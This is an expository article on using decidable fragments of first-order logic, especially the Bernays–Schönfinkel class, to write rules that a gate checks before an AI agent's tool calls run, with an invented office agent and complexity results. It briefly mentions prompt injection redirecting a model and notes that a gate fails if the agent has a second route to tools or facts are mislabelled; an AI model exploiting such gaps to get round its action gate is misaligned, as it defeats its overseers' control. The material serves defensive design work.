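# Decidable fragments of first-order logic as rule languages for checking AI agents' actions

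## What does checking a proposed action against logical rules involve?

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. Engineers now use parts of it to write rules for what an AI agent may do. An AI agent here is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, which are programs that let it send email, move money or change files. Engineers place a gate between the model and the tools. The gate is a program that checks each proposed action against the rules and either allows or blocks it.

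A gate is of little use if it sometimes runs forever, and full first-order logic allows questions that no algorithm can settle in every case. Fragments of the logic, which restrict how formulas may be written, can make a class of questions decidable, meaning that one algorithm always halts with the right yes or no. Checking an action against the rules can mean several different questions, which vary widely in difficulty, and one of them is decidable even with no restriction on the rules.

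### From tool call to verdict

A language model only produces text, so other software has to read a request such as "send payroll.xlsx to Kline" and call the mail program. The Amazon Web Services article *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that limits on the model's actions should be enforced at this point, between the request and the call. The model can't be trusted to enforce them itself, because prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read) can redirect it. Checks inside each tool are more robust, but they end up scattered over many programs, which makes them hard to audit.

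*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called FORGE that checks each tool call before it runs. The gate suspends the call and turns the tool's name and arguments into logical facts. It adds facts about who is acting, taken from verified credentials, and facts about earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced the call. Then it computes everything that follows from the rules and these facts. If a denial follows, the call never runs, and the agent receives an explanation and may try something else. If a permission follows and no denial does, the gate releases the call.

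Other designs are simpler. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reduces the gate to one function, CHECK(tool, args, facts), which returns either "allow" or "block" together with the rule responsible. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python functions that read the tool call's arguments and the contents of a database.

Whatever the design, the guarantee is conditional. Palumbo and colleagues state that every relevant action must pass through the gate before it takes effect, and that the facts must faithfully describe what happened. If the agent has a second route to the mail server, or if someone has mislabelled the payroll file, data can leak even when the rules are applied correctly. The rules must also express what their author meant, since checking at run time can't fix a rule that doesn't.

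Because of the second condition, security depends on where each fact comes from. Yu and colleagues' system takes facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's messages. It never treats an agent's statement that "the user has approved this transfer" as a fact, so an attacker gains nothing by inducing the agent to make it. *ActGov* (2026) relaxes this a little by letting an isolated LLM fill in certain records, such as where a parameter came from. Fixed predicates still determine the verdict, but it can be wrong if the LLM fills in a record incorrectly.

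### An office agent and its six rules

Suppose an invented agent sends files and pays invoices for a small firm, and its rules are written in logic. A constant, such as payroll or ana, names one object. A predicate names a property or a relation. For example, Secret(payroll) means that the payroll file is secret, and Approved(ana, p17) means that Ana approved payment 17. Statements like these, which apply a predicate only to named objects, are called ground facts. A variable, such as f or r, stands for an unspecified object, and a quantifier specifies how many objects the statement is about. The quantifier ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is at least one". The connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then).

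In the firm's rules below, MaySend(f,r) means "the agent may send file f to recipient r" and MayPay(p) means "the agent may make payment p".

- R1: no secret file goes to an external recipient.
  ∀f∀r (MaySend(f,r) → ¬(Secret(f) ∧ External(r)))
- R2: a permitted payment has an approver.
  ∀p (MayPay(p) → ∃a Approved(a,p))
- R3: delegation of authority is transitive.
  ∀x∀y∀z ((Delegates(x,y) ∧ Delegates(y,z)) → Delegates(x,z))
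- R4: a large payment needs two different approvers.
  ∀p ((MayPay(p) ∧ Large(p)) → ∃a∃b (Approved(a,p) ∧ Approved(b,p) ∧ ¬(a = b)))
- R5: payments to one recipient stay under a daily cap.
- R6: the agent sends nothing after an administrator has revoked its access.

These rules differ in logical form, although they look similar. R1 uses only "for every". R2 puts "there is" after "for every", and the order matters because ∃a∀p would require one person to approve every payment. R3 links three variables in a chain, though no single fact in it mentions all three. R4 needs the equality sign to express that two people are distinct. R5 requires addition and R6 requires an order of events in time, so both remain in words for now.

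A structure gives the symbols a formal meaning. It consists of a collection of objects, called the domain, and, for each predicate, a list of the objects or pairs of objects of which the predicate is true. In one small structure, the domain contains two files, payroll and menu, and two recipients, ana and kline. Secret is true only of payroll, and External is true only of kline. In any structure, each sentence of the language is either true or false.

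A sentence is satisfiable if it is true in at least one structure, and valid if it is true in all of them. R1 is satisfiable but not valid, as a useful rule should be, since a valid rule could never block anything. A set of sentences entails another sentence if every structure that makes the whole set true also makes that sentence true. This holds exactly when the set together with the negation of that sentence is unsatisfiable. A program that tests satisfiability can therefore also test validity and entailment.

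### One rule, three tasks

Suppose the agent proposes to send the payroll file to Kline, and the gate holds the full list of facts just given. This list is the state, the finite set of known facts against which the gate evaluates a rule. The gate adds MaySend(payroll, kline) to the state and computes whether R1 is still true. For payroll and kline, the part before the arrow is true. The part after the arrow is false, because Secret(payroll) and External(kline) are both true. R1 is therefore false, and the gate blocks the call. If the agent had proposed to send the menu instead, R1 would have been true.

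Evaluation means computing whether a rule is true in a fully known finite state. It terminates for every first-order sentence because each quantifier amounts to a loop over a finite list. The gate does not have to repeat the whole loop for each proposal. If R1 held before the proposal, only the pair in the new fact can break it.

Evaluating a rule such as R3 requires deciding whether to use it to test the records or to add facts to them. Suppose the records show that Ana delegated to Ben and Ben to Chen, but contain nothing about Ana and Chen. If R3 is used as a test, it is false in this state, and the gate would block every action. The sensible response is to use R3 to add the missing fact about Ana and Chen. Palumbo and colleagues use rules in this second way. One of their rules marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, and the gate applies the rule until no new marks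 appear.

If the gate has the fact that the payroll file is secret but no information on whether Kline is external, the prohibition does not follow. Kline could be an outsider, in which case R1 forbids the email, or a colleague, in which case R1 does not apply. The prohibition would follow if the gate also had a general statement such as "everyone at a supplier's address is external" and the fact that Kline has such an address. This second task, called entailment, is to determine whether a permission or prohibition holds in every situation consistent with the rules and the known facts.

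Entailment can also give an answer that doesn't rest on any single known fact. Suppose Kline is external and, because a label was lost, the firm knows only that at least one of two files, payroll and bonus, is secret. It follows from R1 that the agent may not send Kline both files, but not which of the two is forbidden. The gate has to reason by cases because it has no single state on which to evaluate the rule.

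Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, give this task its standard form. They collect the facts and general statements about the world in a formula E, the environment, and write each policy as a condition under which someone is, or is not, permitted to do something. To ask whether t may do t′ is then to ask whether

E ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → Permitted(t,t′)

is valid, where p₁ to pₙ are the policies. To ask whether t′ is forbidden, one puts ¬ in front of Permitted. Both formulas can fail to be valid, and in that case the action is unregulated. Ordinary English blurs the distinction. As Halpern and Weissman point out, "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog" clearly forbids everyone else, but it may or may not permit the librarians. R1 is free of that ambiguity, since it can yield prohibitions and never a permission. However many facts about files and people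 the firm adds, a structure in which the agent may send nothing at all makes R1 true.

The third task, rule-set analysis, checks the rules themselves before any action. Suppose the firm adds the rule ∀f∀r (Auditor(r) → MaySend(f,r)), which lets auditors receive every file. A satisfiability test finds no conflict between this rule and R1, because both are true in a structure without auditors. The set becomes unsatisfiable only when the analyst adds the assumption that some file is secret and some auditor is external. The analyst must therefore choose which situations to test, and a report that the rules are "consistent" means little unless it states those situations.

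Leaving such a conflict in place can make the rules entail claims about the world that nobody intended. R1 and the auditor rule together entail that if any secret file exists, there are no external auditors, which nobody at the firm meant to claim. Halpern and Weissman give an example in which a permission arises this way. Faculty may chair committees, students may not, and anyone who is not faculty may take naps. The first two rules together imply that no student is a faculty member, so Alice, a student, may nap, although no record states that she is not on the faculty.

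Analysis can also find redundant rules. For example, if all competitors are external, R1 already entails a rule against sending secret files to competitors. It can also find rules that never apply, such as a refund permission in an AWS example that requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum at once.

### Missing facts and default verdicts

Most real gates evaluate rules against incomplete records, so their results can depend on how they treat a missing fact. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) sets out the two possibilities. A fact that is neither stated nor provable is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. People make the closed-world assumption when they find no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in an airline timetable and conclude that none exists.

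Reiter gives an example with four teachers, a to d, three students, A to C, and a table with four entries recording who teaches whom. The table shows a and b teaching B, so the natural answer to the query "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is nobody, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. Getting the natural answer would require storing the eight negative facts beside the four positive ones, and in a database of realistic size, negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones. The closed-world assumption makes it unnecessary to store them because, in Reiter's summary, "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false".

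The closed-world reading assumes that the firm's knowledge is complete. De Giacomo and Levesque note in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* that a simple evaluation procedure is logically correct in general only for closed-world knowledge bases, though it remains usable in some open-world settings. The assumption can also contradict what the firm knows. In the earlier example, the firm knows that payroll or bonus is secret but cannot prove either one secret, so the closed-world reading makes both public. Reiter showed that this kind of contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are statements that have at most one unnegated atom when written as a list of alternatives. They include plain facts and simple if-then rules without negation.

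For a gate, it matters most whether a missing record blocks an action or allows it. R2 fails and the payment stops if the record of Ana's approval is missing. But if the payroll file's label is missing, the closed-world reading treats the file as non-secret and R1 lets it through. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their rule format, where a missing fact causes a precondition to block the action but lets the action pass a prohibition silently. Their compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

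The firm could treat R1 likewise and require positive evidence:

∀f∀r (MaySend(f,r) → (Public(f) ∨ Internal(r))).

This rule is equivalent to R1 if every file is labelled correctly. When a label is missing, the rule refuses, so a new file can't leave the firm until somebody labels it. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many files the agent handles and who labels them.

Default deny means refusing a request when no rule applies to it. People easily confuse this with the closed-world assumption, a separate choice that treats missing facts as false. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes how Cedar, the rule language of Amazon's gate, reaches a decision. Cedar denies a request if any rule that forbids it matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one rule that permits it matches, and denies it if none does. FORGE follows the same procedure when a rule matches, but lets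 whoever deploys it choose the decision when none does.

Under default deny, the office agent could do nothing if R1 to R6 were the only rules, because none of them grants a permission. The firm would have to add one, such as a rule that the agent may send files to clients. But a prohibition can still fail under default deny when a fact is missing. If a payroll file is unlabelled, the new rule matches and R1 does not, so the agent can send the file to a client.

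### Measuring what an answer costs

Computer scientists classify questions by how the work of answering them grows, in the worst case, with the length of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes P, the first class below, as a formal criterion for what is feasible. The classes that matter for rule languages are listed below in order of increasing difficulty.

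- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the input length n.
- NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate may take a long search.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions with two nested searches, for instance whether every choice of one short object has a matching choice of another that passes a quick test.
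- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME allows a number of steps that is exponential in a polynomial of n, such as 2ⁿ.
- NEXPTIME is to EXPTIME as NP is to P: a "yes" has a certificate of up to exponential length that an algorithm can verify in exponential time.
- 2EXPTIME allows a doubly exponential number of steps, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

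Each class includes the ones before it. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, but nobody has proved whether P differs from NP. A question is hard for a class if every question in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For an input of length 50, n² is 2,500 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take thirteen days at a billion steps per second. A doubly exponential count exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps at length 10. These are worst-case counts, and a program may still answer typical questions in a "hard" class quickly.

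The complexity of checking an action at a gate also depends on what counts as the input. *On the Complexity of Database Queries* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1997) explains the two usual measures, which apply here if "rule" replaces "query" and "state" replaces "database". Data complexity holds the rule fixed and measures how the time or memory needed grows with the state. Combined complexity counts both as input and is typically one exponential higher. For example, evaluating first-order sentences has data complexity within P, but its combined complexity is PSPACE-complete. Krötzsch (2016), in *Database Theory*, points out a weakness of combined complexity, which is that it does not distinguish a two-kilobyte query on two terabytes of data from a two-terabyte query on two kilobytes.

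Data complexity seems to suit the office agent, which has six short rules and perhaps thousands of records, but a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee fast evaluation. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis warn that the exponent can grow with the rule, which makes the bound hardly practical for large amounts of data even when the rule is short. R4 has three variables, so checking it with three nested loops over 10,000 objects takes 10¹² iterations. The proposed call fixes the payment, which leaves 10⁸, and an index of approvals by payment reduces that to a handful. Other rules are harder to speed up. A rule requiring a committee of k people, every two of whom have worked together, contains the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a network, and all known algorithms for that problem have k in the exponent of their running time.

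Analyzing a rule set involves no state, so the rules are the whole input, and any exponential growth in computation with their length applies in full.

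## Which checks are impossible in full first-order logic?

An algorithm can evaluate every first-order rule in a known finite state. No algorithm can handle every case of entailment or rule-set analysis, even if the rules are limited to permissions or the states are limited to finite ones.

### Evaluation always halts

Carral (2019), in the lecture *Complexity of FO Query Answering*, gives a short recursive procedure for evaluating a first-order (FO) sentence in a given state. Its steps depend on the form of the sentence.

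- For a ground fact such as Secret(payroll), it looks the fact up and returns true if the state contains it.
- For ¬ψ, it evaluates ψ and returns the opposite.
- For ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂, it evaluates both parts and returns true if both are true.
- For ∃x ψ, it puts each object in turn in place of x and evaluates the result. It returns true at the first success and false if the objects run out.

The remaining symbols are abbreviations. For example, ∀x ψ means ¬∃x ¬ψ, and φ → ψ means ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ). Each call works on a shorter sentence than the call that made it, and each loop runs over a finite list, so the procedure halts.

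For a rule with k nested quantifiers, the loops test about nᵏ cases over n objects. R3, the rule that delegation is transitive, has three quantifiers, so a firm of 1,000 people has 10⁹ triples to test. That takes at least a second at a billion steps per second, which is slow if the gate has to do it before every email.

An index removes most of this work. Suppose each of the 1,000 people has delegated to five people. For each of the 5,000 recorded delegations from x to y, the program fetches the five people y delegated to and looks up whether x delegated to them too, which takes 25,000 lookups in total. However unevenly the 5,000 delegations are distributed, each combines with at most 1,000 others, so the check takes at most five million lookups. If R3 already held and Ana now delegates to Ben, the program only has to check the people who delegated to Ana and the people Ben delegated to,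 which takes at most 2,000 lookups.

*A Fine-Grained Dichotomy for Bounded-Variable Query Evaluation* (Nakamura and Uezato, 2026) gives general bounds of this kind. Checking a rule with k variables (three or more) and all its quantifiers at the front takes slightly fewer than mᵏ⁻¹ steps, where m is the number of recorded facts. For a rule shaped like R3, that is about m². The paper also proves that for rules with nested quantifiers and four or more variables, no exponent of m smaller than k is enough for all such rules, assuming a conjecture about the difficulty of a certain satisfiability problem.

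The number of variables in a rule matters more than its length, and a rule can often reuse variables. Suppose a rule tests whether a chain of five delegations leads from x to y. If each person in the chain has a separate variable, the rule has six variables, and 1,000 people give 10¹⁸ combinations. But once the program has found who is two steps from x, it no longer needs the person in between, so the rule can reuse that person's variable. Nakamura and Uezato write such a chain with three variables, so an algorithm that stores the result for each part of the formula needs tables of at most 10⁹ entries.

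Some rules take far less computation to check than they appear to. *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases* (Chandra and Merlin, 1977) opens with a query about six objects. In an office, the equivalent query would ask whether three people have each delegated to the same three people. Nested loops over all six take n⁶ steps for n people. But the query does not require the people to be different, so a single delegation makes it true, and the program only has to check whether the delegation table is empty.

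The order of the lookups can also affect how long a check takes. To find three people who delegated to one another in a circle, an ordinary database combines its tables two at a time. According to *Skew Strikes Back* (2013), a survey of algorithms for combining tables, this takes on the order of N² steps on some tables of N entries. The newer algorithms in the survey have optimal worst-case running times.

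None of this changes the worst case when the rule itself can grow. Chandra and Merlin proved that evaluation is PSPACE-complete in combined complexity, and that it stays so for one fixed state with two objects and a single fact. The reason is that quantifiers over two objects can imitate quantifiers over the truth values true and false. Let the objects be 0 and 1, and let True hold only of 1. Then the rule

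∀x∃y ((True(x) ∨ True(y)) ∧ (¬True(x) ∨ ¬True(y)))

asks whether every truth value has an opposite. Every puzzle of this kind, with any number of alternating choices, becomes a rule about the same two objects, and solving such puzzles is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Checking a fixed rule takes little memory. Vardi (1982), in *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages*, is the primary source for separating the influence of the data from that of the query. In a later lecture, *Database Queries*, he gives the data complexity of first-order logic as logarithmic space. Carral's procedure needs so little memory because it only stores its place in the rule and which object each variable currently stands for. With 1,000 people, an object takes ten bits, so the three variables of R3 take thirty. Siebertz and Vigny (2024), in *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems*, note that the length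 of the rule in general has to stay in the exponent of the running time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time.

The office's rules are short, so PSPACE-completeness is not a problem for its gate. A more practical limitation is that first-order logic can't express some conditions at all. Siebertz and Vigny give two examples, general comparisons of quantity and connectedness in a network. R4 can require two approvers because two is a fixed number, but no first-order rule over these predicates can require more approvers than objectors, or require that some chain of delegations, however long, lead from the owner to Ben.

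### Why no algorithm decides entailment

Rules and known facts entail a conclusion if it is true in every structure that fits them. There are usually infinitely many such structures, some with infinitely many objects, so a program can't check them all. It can instead search for a proof, since every valid first-order sentence has one. The search eventually finds a proof if the prohibition follows from the firm's rules, but it may run forever if the prohibition doesn't follow.

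David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked in 1928 for a method that would always give an answer, a problem known as the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"). In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church (1936) proved that no such method exists. He had already shown that no algorithm decides which statements are provable in certain systems of arithmetic. He took one such system, replaced its arithmetic functions with predicates and combined its extra axioms into one sentence U. A statement R is then provable in the system exactly when U → R is provable in pure first-order logic. An algorithm for pure logic would therefore decide the arithmetic too, which is impossible.

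Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, reached the same result independently by reasoning about computing machines. For each machine, he constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will. First-order sentences can describe a machine's run because the run can be written as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. One predicate can record which symbol is in which cell at which moment, and a few general sentences can state how each row determines the next.

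A permission question looks much more modest than a question about arbitrary machines. Halpern and Weissman show that it is just as hard if policies may contain any first-order condition. Take any sentence f that does not mention Permitted, and write P for Permitted(t,t′). Suppose there is one policy, f → P, and no facts about the world. The question whether t may do t′ is then whether (f → P) → P is valid. Since A → B means ¬A ∨ B, the formula can be rewritten step by step:

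(f → P) → P
is equivalent to ¬(¬f ∨ P) ∨ P,
which is equivalent to (f ∧ ¬P) ∨ P,
which is equivalent to f ∨ P.

The formula f ∨ P is valid exactly when f is. If f is valid, so is f ∨ P. If f is not valid, some structure makes it false. We can change that structure so that t lacks permission to do t′, which makes P false. This leaves f false, because f does not mention Permitted, so f ∨ P is false too.

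An algorithm for permission questions would therefore decide the validity of every such f, which Church and Turing proved impossible. In the office example, f could be Turing's formula for some machine, and the firm's only rule could be "if f, the agent may send the menu to Ana". To decide whether the permission follows, the gate would have to determine whether the machine ever prints a 0.

No firm would write that rule on purpose, so it matters how complicated f has to be. Halpern and Weissman prove that the problem is undecidable even when f has a single alternation of quantifiers, meaning that with all quantifiers moved to the front, a block of one kind is followed by a block of the other, as in ∃∃∀ or ∀∃. It remains undecidable even if Permitted is the only predicate in f. Their argument then needs an extra step, because changing Permitted could change whether f is true. They use an f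 without constants, so that nothing in f singles out t or t′. If f ∨ P is valid, f must then be true in every structure where at least one permission is missing. That leaves only the structures where everyone may do everything, and f is easy to check there because Permitted is always true. Church had already noted in his last footnote that validity is undecidable for sentences with three existential quantifiers followed by universal ones.

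Not every "there is" in a policy creates an alternation. Halpern and Weissman's example is "anyone who is accompanied by a librarian may enter the stacks". Although "a librarian" suggests ∃, the rule is equivalent to one with two universal quantifiers: for every visitor and every librarian, if the librarian accompanies the visitor, the visitor may enter. The same rewriting works for "the agent may make a payment that somebody has approved". It does not work for R2, which has a real alternation, ∀∃, because it requires that an approver exist for every permitted payment.

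The theorem shows that no single program can give the right answer for every rule set in the class. It does not make R2 itself undecidable, and many questions about R2 are easy to answer by hand.

Banning alternation is still not enough if rules may contain function symbols. A function symbol builds a name for one object from the name of another, as manager(ana) names Ana's manager. The construction repeats without end: manager(manager(ana)), and so on. A finite rule set can thus speak of an unlimited supply of objects, which can serve as the successive moments of a computation. Halpern and Weissman prove that queries of the form

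∀x₁∀x₂ (f → Permitted(c,c′)) → Permitted(c,c′)

are undecidable even if f has no quantifiers and contains only Permitted and one function of one argument. Here c and c′ are constants. The variables x₁ and x₂ occur only in f, so the policy amounts to "if some x₁ and x₂ satisfy f, then c may do c′". The earlier rewriting then reduces the query to the validity of ∃x₁∃x₂ f, which is already an undecidable problem.

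This result is a problem for agent rules because a tool call looks like a function. The natural way to write "the agent may send f to r" is Permitted(agent, send(f,r)), where send builds an action from a file and a recipient. The office's rules avoid the function symbol by using the predicate MaySend(f,r), but this approach needs a separate predicate for each tool. Halpern and Weissman's own language, Lithium, keeps functions and restricts the rules in other ways. Entailment becomes decidable if both functions and alternation are removed, though deciding it can still take a lot of computation.

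### Finite states do not restore decidability

Infinite structures affect a gate's answers, even though a firm has finitely many files and employees. Suppose the firm combines R3 with the rules that nobody delegates to themselves and that everybody has received authority from somebody.

∀x ¬Delegates(x,x)
∀x∃y Delegates(y,x)

No finite firm can satisfy all three rules. If we trace back from Ana to someone who delegated to her, then to someone who delegated to that person, and so on, somebody must eventually appear twice, and R3 then implies that this person delegated to themselves. But the rules are consistent in an infinite structure, such as the integers with each number delegating to all larger ones. A program that tests satisfiability over all structures would therefore report that the rules are consistent, although the firm could never comply with them.

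The logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that the problem remains undecidable even if we ask only about finite structures, as long as the language has at least one predicate relating two objects. The proof again describes a machine's run as a table. If the machine halts, the table is finite and a finite structure can represent it. Otherwise, no finite structure can represent it. An algorithm for deciding whether a sentence is true in some finite structure could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

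Restricting states to finite structures does change which answers a program can eventually reach. Over all structures, a proof search eventually confirms every entailment that holds, but it may run forever on one that fails. Over finite structures, a program can eventually refute every entailment that fails by trying all structures with one object, then all with two, and so on, until it finds a state in which the rules are true and the prohibition is false. If there is no such state, the program has no general way to determine when to stop, because no computable function of the rules bounds the size of the smallest counterexample.

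The difficulty comes from not knowing the size of the state. If the firm fixes a complete list of objects and only the facts about them are uncertain, the number of possible states is finite and entailment is decidable. But there can still be too many states to try them all. With ten people, Delegates can hold or fail for each of 100 pairs, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

### Does a gate need more than evaluation?

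When the records are complete and trustworthy, a gate can evaluate full first-order rules without deciding entailment, because it only has to judge one action in one state. Some of the office's records come close to that by their nature. If the firm counts an approval as given only once Ana has entered it in the payment system, an approval missing from the system does not exist, and evaluating R2 gives the correct answer. The same holds for delegations.

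Records that describe the outside world, by contrast, can be incomplete. Kline may be external, or a file secret, even if no one has recorded it, and R1 can miss a secret file that has no label. Someone can also omit a record deliberately. In an example from Halpern and Weissman, Alice may apply for a loan if she does not have bad credit, and under the closed-world assumption she can hide bad credit by withholding her credit report. Evaluation still halts promptly, but it uses records chosen by someone with an interest in the result.

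A gate could instead mark a missing fact as unknown and carry on evaluating. Halpern and Weissman describe XACML, an XML-based policy language, as treating negation in roughly this way. Suppose one policy lets Alice play if she is good and another lets her play if she is not. She may play in either case, but XACML might not grant permission unless the environment settles whether she is good. The method avoids searching for proofs, but it misses conclusions that need reasoning by cases. When the missed conclusion is a permission, the gate is too strict. But if one office rule forbade sending bonus to internal recipients and another forbade sending it to external ones, the gate would miss the prohibition on sending it to Kline, which holds whether Kline is internal or external. If a general permission to send files were in force, the gate would let the file out.

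Evaluating rules against the current records, even perfect ones, isn't enough to compare two rule sets. If the firm rewrites its rules and wants to know whether the new version allows anything the old one blocked, checking today's state can reveal a difference but can't show that none will arise later. Halpern and Weissman discuss a group of libraries that want to find conflicts between their policies before merging them. If each library lists only what it permits, the combined list is always consistent, because a structure that permits everything makes it true. A conflict over lending adult books to minors then goes unnoticed. If the libraries treat everything unlisted as forbidden, nearly any difference becomes a conflict, even one library having a computer lab and the other not. A useful comparison needs explicit prohibitions as well as permissions, and a test of whether all of them can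 be true together.

Fewer variables make a rule faster to evaluate, but Vardi notes that finding the smallest number with which a first-order query can be written is also undecidable. A firm can therefore use full first-order logic for rules that it only evaluates on complete records. If it also wants to query rules when facts are missing, or compare one version of the rules with the next, it can set a time limit and accept that some questions will go unanswered. That is acceptable for an analyst working before deployment, but a gate would have to block the action whenever time ran out, even if the rules allowed it.

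## How does the Bernays–Schönfinkel class make checks decidable, and at what cost?

The Bernays–Schönfinkel class consists of the sentences that avoid both features that make entailment undecidable: they contain no function symbols and no "there is" that depends on a "for every". With all quantifiers moved to the front, such a sentence has the form

∃x₁…∃xₘ ∀y₁…∀yₙ φ,

where φ has no quantifiers and either block may be empty. R1 and R3 belong to the class, and so does every ground fact.

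Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel proved in 1928 that an algorithm can decide which of these sentences are satisfiable, eight years before Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can do so for all of first-order logic. *Skolemization and Decidability of the Bernays–Schönfinkel Class in Gödel Logics* (Baaz, Gamsakhurdia and Lolic, 2025) also states the result for validity, where the universal block comes first because negating a sentence turns each ∀ into ∃ and each ∃ into ∀. According to *Separateness of Variables* (2019), Frank Ramsey extended the original proof to cover equality. Computer scientists often call the class EPR, for "effectively propositional", because an algorithm can translate its sentences into formulas without variables or quantifiers.

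### Why small structures are enough

A satisfiable sentence of the class with m leading existential quantifiers and k constants is true in some structure with at most max(1, m + k) objects. An example shows why. Suppose a firm's records mention Ana and Ben, delegation is transitive (R3), and somebody has received authority from nobody:

∃x∀y ¬Delegates(y,x).

If a firm of 1,000 people satisfies all this, we can delete everyone except Ana, Ben and one person who has received authority from nobody, along with every fact that mentions the deleted people. R3 still holds for every three of those who remain, and the third person still has no delegator, because the facts that involve only them have not changed. Three people are therefore enough, or two if the person without a delegator is Ana or Ben.

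The general proof is the same. Take any structure that makes the sentence true, choose one object for each existential variable, and keep only these objects and the ones that the constants name. If there are none, keep any one object. The universal part stays true because deleting objects only removes cases that it has to cover.

The argument fails for R2, because deleting an approver but keeping the payment can make "every permitted payment has an approver" false. It also fails for rules with function symbols. If a function maps each person to their manager, keeping Ana means also keeping her manager, her manager's manager and so on.

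The bound removes the difficulty that Trakhtenbrot found with finite structures. If a prohibition does not follow from rules in the class, there is a counterexample below a size that can be calculated from the rules, so a program can stop searching at that size. Every infinite structure that satisfies a rule set in the class also contains a finite one that satisfies it, so no such rule set is consistent only in an infinite firm.

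*Succinct Definitions in the First Order Theory of Graphs* states another result by Ramsey. If a sentence of the class is true in some structure whose size is at or above a computable threshold, it is true in structures of every size from that threshold up. The threshold depends on the predicates and on how deeply the quantifiers are nested. A rule set that a sufficiently large firm can satisfy therefore doesn't become contradictory merely because the firm grows.

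### Grounding an office question

A program could test every structure up to the size limit, but it is usually better to translate the question into propositional logic, which has only true-or-false statements and the connectives between them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the rules and facts, and add the opposite of the conclusion in question. To test whether a permission follows, add its negation. To test whether a prohibition follows, add the permission.
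2. Replace each leading existential variable with a new constant. Logicians call this step Skolemization.
3. Replace each universal rule with all its instances, one for every way of putting constants in place of its variables. This step is grounding, which Cedar's analyser also applies to its axioms about hierarchies.
4. Treat each ground atom, such as Secret(payroll), as a single true-or-false variable, and pass the result to a propositional solver.

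The conclusion follows if the solver finds no assignment that makes the rules and facts true and the conclusion false. Any assignment it finds describes a structure that is a counterexample. Rules with equality need extra instances, for example that if ana = ben, whatever is true of Ana is true of Ben.

Suppose Kline, who works for a supplier, has delegated authority to Lee, and Lee has delegated authority to Moss. The firm treats everyone who acts on Kline's authority as external. The agent proposes to send the payroll file to Moss, and the records don't show whether Moss is external. Besides R1 and R3, the gate has these facts and one more rule:

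Delegates(kline,lee), Delegates(lee,moss), Secret(payroll)
∀x (Delegates(kline,x) → External(x))

To check whether ¬MaySend(payroll,moss) follows, the gate adds MaySend(payroll,moss) and looks for a contradiction. There are no existential variables to replace. With four constants, R1 has 4² = 16 instances, R3 has 4³ = 64 and the new rule has 4, for a total of 84. These instances contain 40 different ground atoms, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible truth assignments, about a trillion. A solver doesn't have to try them all, because here each step forces the next.

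- The two recorded delegations and an instance of R3 make Delegates(kline,moss) true.
- The rule about Kline's authority then makes External(moss) true.
- Secret(payroll) is a recorded fact, so the instance of R1 for payroll and Moss makes MaySend(payroll,moss) false.
- The gate has added MaySend(payroll,moss) as true, which is a contradiction.

The prohibition therefore follows, and the gate blocks the email. If Lee had not delegated to Moss, the solver could have made External(moss) false and MaySend(payroll,moss) true without breaking any rule. That assignment would show an analyst that the rules leave open the case in which Moss is internal.

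Most of the 84 instances are pointless, such as one about the payroll file delegating authority to Kline. If we tell the program which names stand for people and which for files, R1 has 3 instances, R3 has 27 and the new rule has 3, so the total drops to 33, with 16 ground atoms.

### What grounding costs

With 40 constants, a rule with three universal variables has 40³ = 64,000 instances, which a propositional solver can easily handle. A rule with six has 40⁶, or about 4.1 billion. At 20 bytes each, these instances would take up about 80 gigabytes before the solver started. Doubling the number of constants multiplies the number of instances by 8 for the three-variable rule and by 64 for the six-variable rule.

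Solvers can often avoid generating every instance. Nelson, Dougherty and colleagues describe partial instantiation, which builds a series of smaller propositional problems, in *On the Finite Model Property in Order-Sorted Logic*. In the payroll example, three instances are enough to produce the contradiction, so the solver doesn't need the other 81. When the conclusion does not follow, the solver must also make sure that no remaining instance rules out the assignment it has found.

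No such technique avoids exponential time in the worst case, because satisfiability for the class is NEXPTIME-complete. *Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey with Simple Bounds is NEXPTIME-complete* (Voigt and Weidenbach, 2015) credits this result to *Complexity results for classes of quantificational formulas* (Lewis, 1980). The upper bound holds because a list of the facts in one small structure is enough to certify that the rules are satisfiable. The list can be exponentially long, since a predicate with r arguments has nʳ possible facts over n objects, and r can grow with the length of the rules. Checking the list against every instance of the rules also takes at most exponential time.

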